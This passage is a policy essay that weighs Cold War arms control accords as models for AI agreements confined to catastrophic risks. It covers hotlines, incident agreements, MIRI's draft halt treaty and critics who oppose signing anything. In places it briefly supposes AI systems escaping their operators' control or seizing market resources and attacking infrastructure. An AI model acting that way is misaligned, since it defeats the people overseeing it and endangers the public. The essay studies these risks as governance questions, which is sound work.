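# Cold War single-issue arms control accords as models for AI agreements limited to catastrophic risks

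## Four Cold War accords and the idea of a catastrophe-only AI agreement

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded four agreements that each dealt with one narrow danger: a crisis in which the two leaders could not reach each other in time, fallout from nuclear tests, nuclear weapons in orbit, and collisions between warships. The first three came while much larger plans for disarmament were stalled. Some writers on AI policy now cite the four as models for a catastrophe-only AI agreement. Its duties would concern only very large harms, such as loss of control of an AI system or AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and it would leave all other AI policy to each state.

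### What the four accords require

The Hotline Agreement set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for the line on its own territory, for keeping it working at all times, and for promptly delivering messages from the other head of government to its own. The line was a telegraph circuit with a radio backup, and an annex covers details such as who supplies the printers and a year's worth of spare parts.

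The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids its parties to set off any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They may still test underground, so long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond their borders. The ban also covers peaceful explosions because other states could not easily tell them from weapon tests without extra controls, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

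The Outer Space Treaty is longer, with articles on the rescue of astronauts and on liability for damage from falling objects. Article IV contains its arms control provisions. The parties agree not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They also agree not to build military bases or test weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies.

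The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for how two hostile navies behave near each other. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarises the rules as requiring ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and refrain from mock attacks or shining lights at the other's bridge, and requiring pilots to approach with caution. The navies give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, report incidents through their naval attachés (the officers posted to each other's capitals) and meet once a year to review the record.

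| | Hotline Agreement | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 20 June 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 27 January 1967 | 25 May 1972 |
| First parties | United States, Soviet Union | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom; open to all states | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom and others; open to all states | United States, Soviet Union |
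| What it covers | One direct line between the two governments | All nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and underground ones whose debris crosses a border | Weapons of mass destruction stationed in space; bases and weapon tests on celestial bodies | Behaviour of ships and aircraft near each other on and over the high seas |
| What it leaves out | All weapons and all military activity | Other underground tests; the making and keeping of nuclear weapons | Missiles that only pass through space; on the usual reading, conventional weapons in orbit | Encounters between submarines; the size and arming of fleets; fixed minimum distances |
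| How parties check compliance | No procedure; a dead line gives itself away | Each state's own sensors | Each state's own tracking of space objects; visits only to sites on celestial bodies | What crews see for themselves, attaché reports, yearly review |
| Legal form | Executive agreement | Treaty; Senate vote of 80 to 19 | Treaty; unanimous Senate vote | Executive agreement |
| Status | Modernised by agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988 | In force | In force; 115 parties in June 2024 | No withdrawal known; yearly meeting held in May 2021 |

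An executive agreement is an international agreement that the US president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. It is legally binding, unlike a political commitment, which is a promise between governments with no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for members of Congress, gives the hotline as an example of an executive agreement. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972), the naval accord took effect on the day it was signed. That left no time for a Senate vote.

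The naval accord's present status is harder to establish than that of the two treaties. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) appears to describe the last yearly meeting on public record. A year later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the naval historian Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, thought the strain could justify withdrawals from such accords, though he added that their negotiators had such times in mind. Russia at least still values agreements of this kind. Kartashov (2026), in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*, reported that in October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss one, and said that similar agreements had long been in force with many NATO countries.

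### The larger schemes beside them

The most ambitious plan of the period was general and complete disarmament, under which all states would give up nearly all their forces and weapons under international control. Both blocs proposed versions of it in the early 1960s, but neither accepted the other's. The idea still influenced the smaller accords. The diplomats who signed the hotline memorandum represented their countries at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and in the preamble to the *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (UK Foreign Office, 1964), the parties call general and complete disarmament their "principal aim".

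The test ban also had a closer alternative, a comprehensive ban that would have covered underground tests too. Talks on it stalled over how to verify that nobody was testing in secret. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The Congressional Research Service reports that 35 of them had done so by May 2025, but the United States and China had not.

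Proposals to keep weapons out of orbit were first part of broad disarmament plans. According to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, the Soviet Union refused to separate the issue from those plans, and it also wanted the United States to give up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Moscow stopped linking these issues only after the test ban.

The naval accord fits the pattern least well. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in May 1972 to sign the first limits on strategic nuclear arms, so the broader effort was succeeding this time. The closest thing to a larger scheme was that the Soviets wanted fixed distances that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Moscow gave way and accepted general rules of conduct, on a promise that the two sides could return to the subject.

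### Narrow is one thing, shallow another

Scope is the range of activities an agreement covers. General and complete disarmament would have had a very broad scope, while the hotline agreement covered only a single cable and its back-up. Depth is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was deep because the United States and the Soviet Union had to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles in the ranges it specified. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was shallow, at least for the United States, because President George W. Bush had already announced that he would cut the US force to the treaty's eventual range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, with or without an agreement.

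An agreement can be narrow without being weak, though people often confuse the two. The test ban covers only nuclear explosions in three environments, but it forbids all of them, even one meant to dig a harbour. The hotline memorandum is just as narrow but forbids nothing, so a government could build any weapon or fight any war without violating it.

An agreement's depth depends on what states would have done without it, and strict wording in the text does not show that either. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty absolutely bans a class of weapons from orbit, yet the US ambassador to the United Nations had said in 1963 that his country had no intention of putting them there. By contrast, the nuclear powers that signed the test ban had all tested in the atmosphere and had to stop.

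Both the test ban and Article IV are also domain limits, rules that apply in a physical place whatever the purpose of the activity. What they prohibit therefore depends largely on where it happens. Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024) notes that the treaty never defines "weapons of mass destruction", and that a missile carrying a nuclear warhead may lawfully fly through space on its way to a target. The parties gave up stationing the weapon there.

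### How states check on each other

Verification is how parties find out whether the others comply. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had an elaborate verification system. The parties exchanged data on their forces, notified each other when they moved them, and checked these declarations in two ways.

One of these was national technical means, a state's own sensors and satellites, used from outside the other state's territory. The United States also relied on them when it backed a 1963 UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. The resolution had no provision for checking compliance, but US officials judged that their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough.

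The second method was on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit sites in a party's territory. New START allowed each side up to 18 such visits a year at short notice. The visits stopped because of the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. A senior State Department official said US intelligence could still confirm that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's caps at the end of 2023, but the government was less sure of its assessments without the treaty's procedures. The treaty expired in February 2026.

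None of the four accords gives anyone the right to inspect sites on another party's soil. The closest provision is Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, which opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice. A state that suspects a satellite in orbit cannot use the article to inspect it.

A confidence-building measure reduces accidents and misreadings without limiting any weapon. The standard example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which, according to FAS, "does not directly affect the size, weaponry, or force structure of the parties". The hotline is another example, and so is the AI incident channel, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up for warnings of serious AI incidents.

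### An agreement about AI catastrophes and nothing else

Lists of the harms such an agreement should address agree on the main ones but differ on marginal cases. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, names the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its use in cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI. The review also lists fake content, unreliable systems and bias, which a catastrophe-only agreement would leave to national law, along with privacy, copyright, jobs and the rules for AI in schools or courts. Cyberattacks would be only partly covered, since most are crimes of ordinary scale and only a few could bring down a country's power supply.

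Negotiators would then have to turn the list into duties. They might base these duties on what a model can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that define "AI capabilities of concern" and build on interests that rival states share, such as keeping dangerous systems from spreading. Other proposals base duties on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because a number is easier to write into law than a capability.

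A catastrophe-only agreement could impose light or very heavy duties. A promise to telephone after an accident would qualify. So would *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text that aims to stop anyone anywhere from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has a narrow scope because it pursues this single aim, and great depth because it would make states give up what their leading companies are now trying to build.

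Research on international AI agreements has drawn more often on bigger treaties than on the four accords. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, took their cases from nuclear safeguards, the strategic arms treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and export controls. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares how states can leave a range of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, but also includes none of the four. The small accords are more closely related to another strand of research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars turn to the Cold War's record with norms, openness and confidence-building measures where formal verification looks impossible.

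A government that guards its sovereignty might sign a catastrophe-only agreement but refuse a general AI treaty. A general treaty would cover what chatbots may tell citizens, how the police use face recognition and which industries the state may favour. Governments disagree on these matters because their politics differ, and signing would give foreigners standing to complain about their choices. But good government at home cannot keep out an engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control. At the British AI summit of 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". A state that promises not to let such a catastrophe start on its own soil gives up a freedom it has little use for, and gets the same promise from its rivals. A shorter list of duties may also mean fewer places to inspect, which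 matters a good deal because inspections can expose commercial and military secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a way of verifying the biological weapons ban for fear of exposing proprietary information. They expect governments to accept openness roughly in proportion to the danger they see, which favours an agreement confined to the worst dangers. Such an agreement can also allow withdrawal. Article IV of the test ban lets each party withdraw on three months' notice, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

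## The case for narrow accords as a model for AI

People who want to copy the Cold War accords need not believe that China is friendly. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* traces the idea to "hawkish but AI-safety-conscious American analysts". They argue that Washington reached arms control agreements with Moscow while relations were hostile, and can do the same with Beijing. The essay's author doubts that such deals will be enough. The full argument for such deals, pieced together from several writers, has five premises.

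1. Rivals refuse broad schemes because of inspection, sovereignty and unequal burdens. The US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a body that advised Congress and the president until 2021, opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons partly on such grounds. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report, the commissioners wrote that checking a ban would take foreign inspectors with short-notice access to the weapons' code, which states are unlikely to grant. They also expected the ban to weigh mainly on countries that keep their word, since Russian and Chinese promises would probably be "empty ones". Disputes over sovereignty surface at the United Nations. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that American and Chinese policy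 statements disagree about the UN's role in overseeing AI and about the values that rules should reflect. The Cold War support for this premise is the stalled comprehensive test ban.

2. Take those demands away and the rivals still share an interest. The 1963 treaty left underground tests alone and so needed no inspectors. The Outer Space Treaty is a second example. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count nuclear weapons in space among the cases where states succeeded in regulating something in advance, and suggest that a ban comes easier while armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon. The hotline rested on a different shared interest. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, both superpowers accepted that war might come, but neither wanted one to begin through an accident or a misunderstanding.

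3. What remains is worth having. Proponents rest this mostly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits it with making collisions and near-collisions between the two navies fewer and less severe. The hotline is harder to judge. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out, but he admits that most such messages are secret and that nobody can rerun history without the line.

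4. Working a small agreement builds habits that allow larger ones. CNAS holds that the hotline and the naval accord helped lead to the 1975 Helsinki conference, which made confidence-building a formal part of East-West diplomacy. A sequence like this does not show that one agreement caused the next. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) offers somewhat better evidence, because it compares the sharing of nuclear-safety technology with different countries. Earlier dealings helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union. The lack of them got in the way with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances there tended to favour sharing.

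5. Some AI catastrophes are a shared interest of this kind. None of the four accords can support this premise, so the evidence has to come from AI itself. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argue that one person with an AI model might engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid from anywhere, and that neither country gains from a race in which either one's models could do such harm. A text from CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes much the same point about small groups acquiring biological capabilities that only state laboratories once had. The two governments have also acted on one such interest. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*,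 calls their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks.

### A hotline and an incidents agreement

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks at the charity Founders Pledge, published his two-part bilateral plan for the United States and China in June 2024, shortly after officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI.

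One proposal is an "AI hotline" covering both military and civilian systems. The US and Chinese governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, which include a Beijing–Washington hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. Ruhl gives two examples of when they might need it. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system from a company in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

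The other part is an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", based on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents and planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that the AI version could require notice of major training runs and of the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. Neither side would have to give up an AI model or a weapon. He deliberately leaves out export controls on advanced chips because they are too sensitive a subject to start with.

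Giving notice of training runs would require more of governments than the other proposals, and it has since become harder to carry out. Ruhl pointed out that American companies already had to report such runs to their own government under a 2023 executive order, but Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025, as Camp and Bachman record. Washington would therefore need another way to learn of the runs before it could promise to announce them. The AI incident channel of September 2026, however, is close to the hotline Ruhl had in mind.

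### Rules of the road for autonomous weapons

In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew on the Incidents at Sea Agreement to propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for CNAS. The National Security Commission on AI took up the proposal soon afterwards, citing them, and envisaged the United States, Russia and China as parties.

Horowitz and Scharre were worried about drones and robot ships that operate out of radio contact, because commanders may be unable to call them back when the political situation changes. If one opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether anyone ordered it to. Warships raised a similar problem in earlier centuries, when captains far from home had to act on their own judgement, and states dealt with it by agreeing on how ships should behave. An agreement for autonomous systems would likewise set rules for their behaviour, mainly in the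 air and at sea. It could also include notice of deployments to disputed areas, consultations between the militaries and perhaps a hotline.

Horowitz and Scharre would have the agreement regulate how autonomous weapons behave rather than their software, because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance from a ship but cannot see its code. Ideally, countries would follow the rules out of self-interest, just as an army benefits from sparing prisoners because killing them gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Countries could still build whatever autonomous weapons they liked.

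CNAS developed the idea in more detail in 2024, this time for American and Chinese uncrewed aircraft and vessels. *Autonomy and International Stability* sorts possible rules by whether the other side could check them. A foreign navy can observe a drone's position, speed, markings, lights and broadcast signals. It cannot readily tell whether software or a distant pilot is steering, what the drone will do if attacked, or how many others are nearby. The study advises against rules on such things. Under its fuller set of measures, the two countries would share radio frequencies so that crews can talk to drones' operators, avoid blinding the drones' sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. Either side could exempt its systems from the measures at any time, except for the nuclear rule. The nuclear rule is an odd exception because the study lists the presence of nuclear weapons among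 the things that nobody can readily check.

These proposals only loosely fit the idea of an agreement limited to catastrophic risks. Most of the encounters they cover would be minor, and the catastrophe they aim to prevent is the war that one might start. They do fill a gap in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) argues that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

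The two American proposals are also less independent of each other than they look. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the fund that Ruhl manages gave CNAS $100,000 to explore an autonomous incidents agreement. Ruhl discloses this when he cites the resulting study.

Support from China therefore counts for more. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army who is now at Tsinghua University, used the 1972 accord to argue for confidence-building measures between the two countries, including on military AI. His *US and China should learn from the Cold War* applies the same lesson to cyber operations, AI and space. He credits verifiable measures with helping to keep the Cold War from turning hot, and he takes the rivalry with the United States as given. But he favors many narrow agreements over one, writing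 that "the longer the list, the smaller the risk of war."

### Sharing how to test AI, but not the results

Knight and Singer want the United States and China to exchange methods for finding and limiting dangerous abilities in AI models, but they do not propose a treaty. Their precedent comes from outside the four accords. American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

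On testing, the two countries would discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, and how to use other AI models in place of some human testers. They would also discuss experiments that measure whether AI advice helps people synthesise dangerous compounds in a laboratory, including how to secure the laboratory and which harmless substances to use instead. On safeguards, they would compare the filters and usage restrictions that developers put around a finished model.

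Knight and Singer would also have each side withhold the tricks that make a model misbehave, the level of biological or chemical knowledge at which a model becomes dangerous, and any method that requires access to a model's inner workings. They would start the exchange with researchers who are close to government but outside it, at institutions such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, and let Britain's AI Security Institute help when relations worsen.

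Sharing advice on AI safety is difficult because the advice can also make a model more capable. The NSCAI commissioners, who cite the same nuclear precedent, were unsure whether AI has any equivalent of those nuclear locks, which made a weapon safer without making it more powerful. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it. He considers it "delicate but doable" to share tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape its operator's control. His rule of thumb is sensible, but it assumes that someone can estimate both percentages before sharing the technique.

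Others would ask for more, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two such plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo favours a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as biosecurity, AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. According to the commentary, both plans go beyond what the next round of talks can achieve. People who want a limited deal therefore disagree about whether it should impose any restraints.

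### What the proponents concede

Most of these writers acknowledge the weak points. According to CNAS's 2024 study, successful confidence-building agreements are rare, negotiating them can use up trust, and either side might drop the rules in a full-blown crisis. In the study's assessment, such an agreement probably would not have prevented the Black Sea collision, since nothing stops a state that wants to break the rules. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents between the United States and China continued after the two countries signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014. Ruhl grants that Beijing has ignored crisis lines, including during the spy balloon incident of 2023, but he sees this as a reason to work harder on building the habit of using them.

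China's attitude to verification is a harder problem for the argument because it bears on the premise about habits. Western governments tend to see confidence-building measures as a way to create trust. The 2024 study reports that China tends to want trust first, and to believe that verification favours the stronger party. If so, a small agreement may have to wait for the trust it is supposed to produce.

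Knight and Singer concede that the Geneva talks of 2024 failed. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats more interested in chip controls. They also say that China lacks the technical means American companies and institutes have for measuring catastrophic risks, and that cooperation is only as valuable as what both sides contribute. But they see China's capacity growing. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

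Lamberth and Scharre concede the most. They read history as showing that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and many armed forces expect AI to change war. Two governments could also settle most things between them during the Cold War, whereas AI is spreading widely and an agreement may need many more parties. In a later piece for Carnegie, Singer (2026) partly agrees. He says some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would have to apply worldwide, and he hopes only that Washington and Beijing can lay the groundwork.

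## The case against: too little to matter, or too hard to check

A government that joins a hotline or accepts rules for drones can keep building more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, therefore regards such measures as early steps at best. Other critics worry instead that friendly talks could lead to limits that the United States would keep and China would ignore.

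### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is also limited to catastrophic risks, but it goes much further than the hotline's supporters want. It would halt progress towards superintelligence while leaving current AI applications in use.

Training an AI model sets billions of numbers that engineers do not write themselves, and nobody can read off from them what the system will aim for. MIRI doubts that developers will solve this problem before someone builds superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38 percent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. MIRI thinks governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance, since nuclear regulators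 already guard against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who puts the odds much lower will probably find the rest of the plan too expensive.

A single AI developer anywhere could endanger everyone, so a pause that covers only some countries just buys time. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The two governments would therefore have to lead a coalition and recruit other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter outsiders who tried to race ahead.

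The plan depends on chips because few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version of the proposal, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored sites. They would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve smaller but still substantial runs.

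The draft would also ban some AI research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year, so without the ban inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

MIRI considers several milder plans and rejects them:

- Governments could wait for clearer signs of danger, but nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a company has trained such a model, governments must also control how people use it.
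- They could monitor only new chips, which would leave enough old ones for a secret project.
- They could ask owners to register chips voluntarily, but Washington would assume that Beijing was hiding some, and Beijing would assume the same of Washington.
- They could invest in defences, but some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay cheaper to carry out than to stop.

MIRI admits that its plan would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. As a last resort, members could use force against a facility building superintelligence. The plan involves foreign inspectors, lost sovereignty and unequal burdens, which are nearly all the reasons that proponents of narrow accords give for why Cold War rivals refused the broad schemes.

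MIRI also says that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States and China to pace AI development, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders seemed uninterested.

The draft therefore sketches a path in stages. Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration and some information sharing. They would then set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs, much as Ruhl proposes. Verified limits would come after that. MIRI calls this a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend it as such, but the path relies on the same hope that small agreements lead to larger ones. If they do not, the two countries would still have the working hotline Ruhl wants but almost nothing that MIRI wants.

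### What MIRI takes from arms control

MIRI's draft cites precedents for its articles, mostly from larger treaties than the four accords. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is a precedent for a numerical limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which shows that states will sometimes accept a limit below what they already have. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspections at short notice. The draft also has a precedent for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants through a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

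MIRI is careful not to claim too much from such examples, which show that governments can set up a mechanism of this kind but not that it would work for AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, the speaker uses them to answer people who think regulating AI is crazy, but warns against concluding that the treaty would be "a super normal thing". The same caution applies to citing the 1963 hotline in support of an AI hotline.

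MIRI also finds arms control misleading as an overall model for the halt. Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading, whereas the halt would stop the superpowers themselves from getting it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) prefers to compare the halt to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as Churchill's with Stalin against Hitler, or that of China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But those allies faced an enemy that had already invaded other countries. MIRI concedes that the AI threat is less clear and expects it to become clearer. Until it does, the comparison shows only how governments might behave if they already shared MIRI's fears.

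### Why others would sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, gave its advice in *AI Dialogue with China*, shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026. The full title ends with "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything".

According to R Street, a treaty can hurt the side that keeps it if another party withdraws openly or cheats in secret. Japan left the Washington naval system in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street sees a high risk of both with AI, which has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage. The number of parameters in a model (the values set by training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research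 programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

The Japanese example does not quite fit this argument. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, and Japan openly left the treaty anyway. A countable unit helps governments catch cheating but cannot keep a party in a treaty. Japan's exit is also a problem for MIRI's draft, which cites the treaty only to show that states can agree to such limits, even though the halt might have to last for decades.

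R Street accepts crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline as a way for adversaries to keep talking, even though the two governments created it by signing a legally binding memorandum. R Street's objection is to limits, and the AI incident channel sets none. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification.

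Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. They argue that Beijing wants AI agreements because it plans to break them. American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg add that a country that obeys a ban stops learning about the banned technology while cheaters continue to learn.

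These critics argue that an inspector could not record any change when the same model writes a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. They want the United States to act alone, deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and develop its own AI as fast as possible. According to a note in their article, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section that contains the inspection argument.

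Their evidence is uneven. They base the claim that China intends to cheat mainly on its conduct in trade and on German and Soviet conduct in arms control. The other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Better inspection would not have given them that will, which is a problem for MIRI's plan as well.

Dodge and Hochberg also list leaks in current export controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that held restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. If officials cannot keep track of chips, they would struggle to verify a halt that requires them to find every large cluster. Export controls also require policing these chips, but they can still work despite some smuggling because they only have to keep China behind.

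The fear of cheating is a much weaker objection to a plain hotline. If Beijing failed to answer, Washington would lose a source of warning, but it would not have given up any AI capability.

### Scholars who accept part of the analogy

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, considers the parallels one by one. He thinks governments could track AI chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. He also sees a use for graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk and presses the others to match it. He suggests the European Union might go first because it trails in AI and cares less about military advantage.

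Other parallels between nuclear weapons and AI fail. Nuclear weapons are hard to copy and governments keep them locked up, while private companies develop AI and others can often replicate it once the first developer has paid for the breakthrough. The kind of stigma that helps stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons would therefore be less effective on its own against AI. AI also affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to address first. McNamara suggests starting with narrower subjects such as autonomous weapons, though in January 2024 he thought even that was unlikely.

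Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), nonproliferation specialists at the James Martin Center in California, also doubt that the old kind of treaty will suit AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* observes that such treaties restrict things that states can define, limit and monitor. The danger from an AI model depends more on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it shapes. They call for anticipatory arms control, meaning restraint before armies are using a technology or governments can hardly restrict it. For AI, much of that restraint would have to come before a company releases a model, so companies are involved in a way that no firm was in 1963.

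In April 2026 the center brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, the Californian site where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers later published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under meaningful human control and that AI developers have an obligation to help anticipate risks.

Shaw and colleagues want a narrow agenda because, they argue, nuclear and biological dangers can get lost at the big AI summits among discussions of innovation and military autonomy. The existing treaty bodies are not doing better. Negotiators at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft, and the conference still ended without consensus. But Shaw and colleagues also want many participants, because rules shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would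 lack legitimacy. The hotline and the naval accord had only two parties each, so they offer little guidance on how to reach agreement among many. The seven principles also have no means of enforcement, and the group itself says that many AI firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make a point similar to R Street's about tonnage. They take nuclear arms control as their main guide, but note that its verification relied on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. They conclude, more mildly than R Street, that the time for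 AI arms control may not have come but that rivals can still use confidence-building measures.

### Where the sides really part

Cold War history cannot show whether superintelligence would kill everyone or what Beijing intends. It can help with five narrower disagreements.

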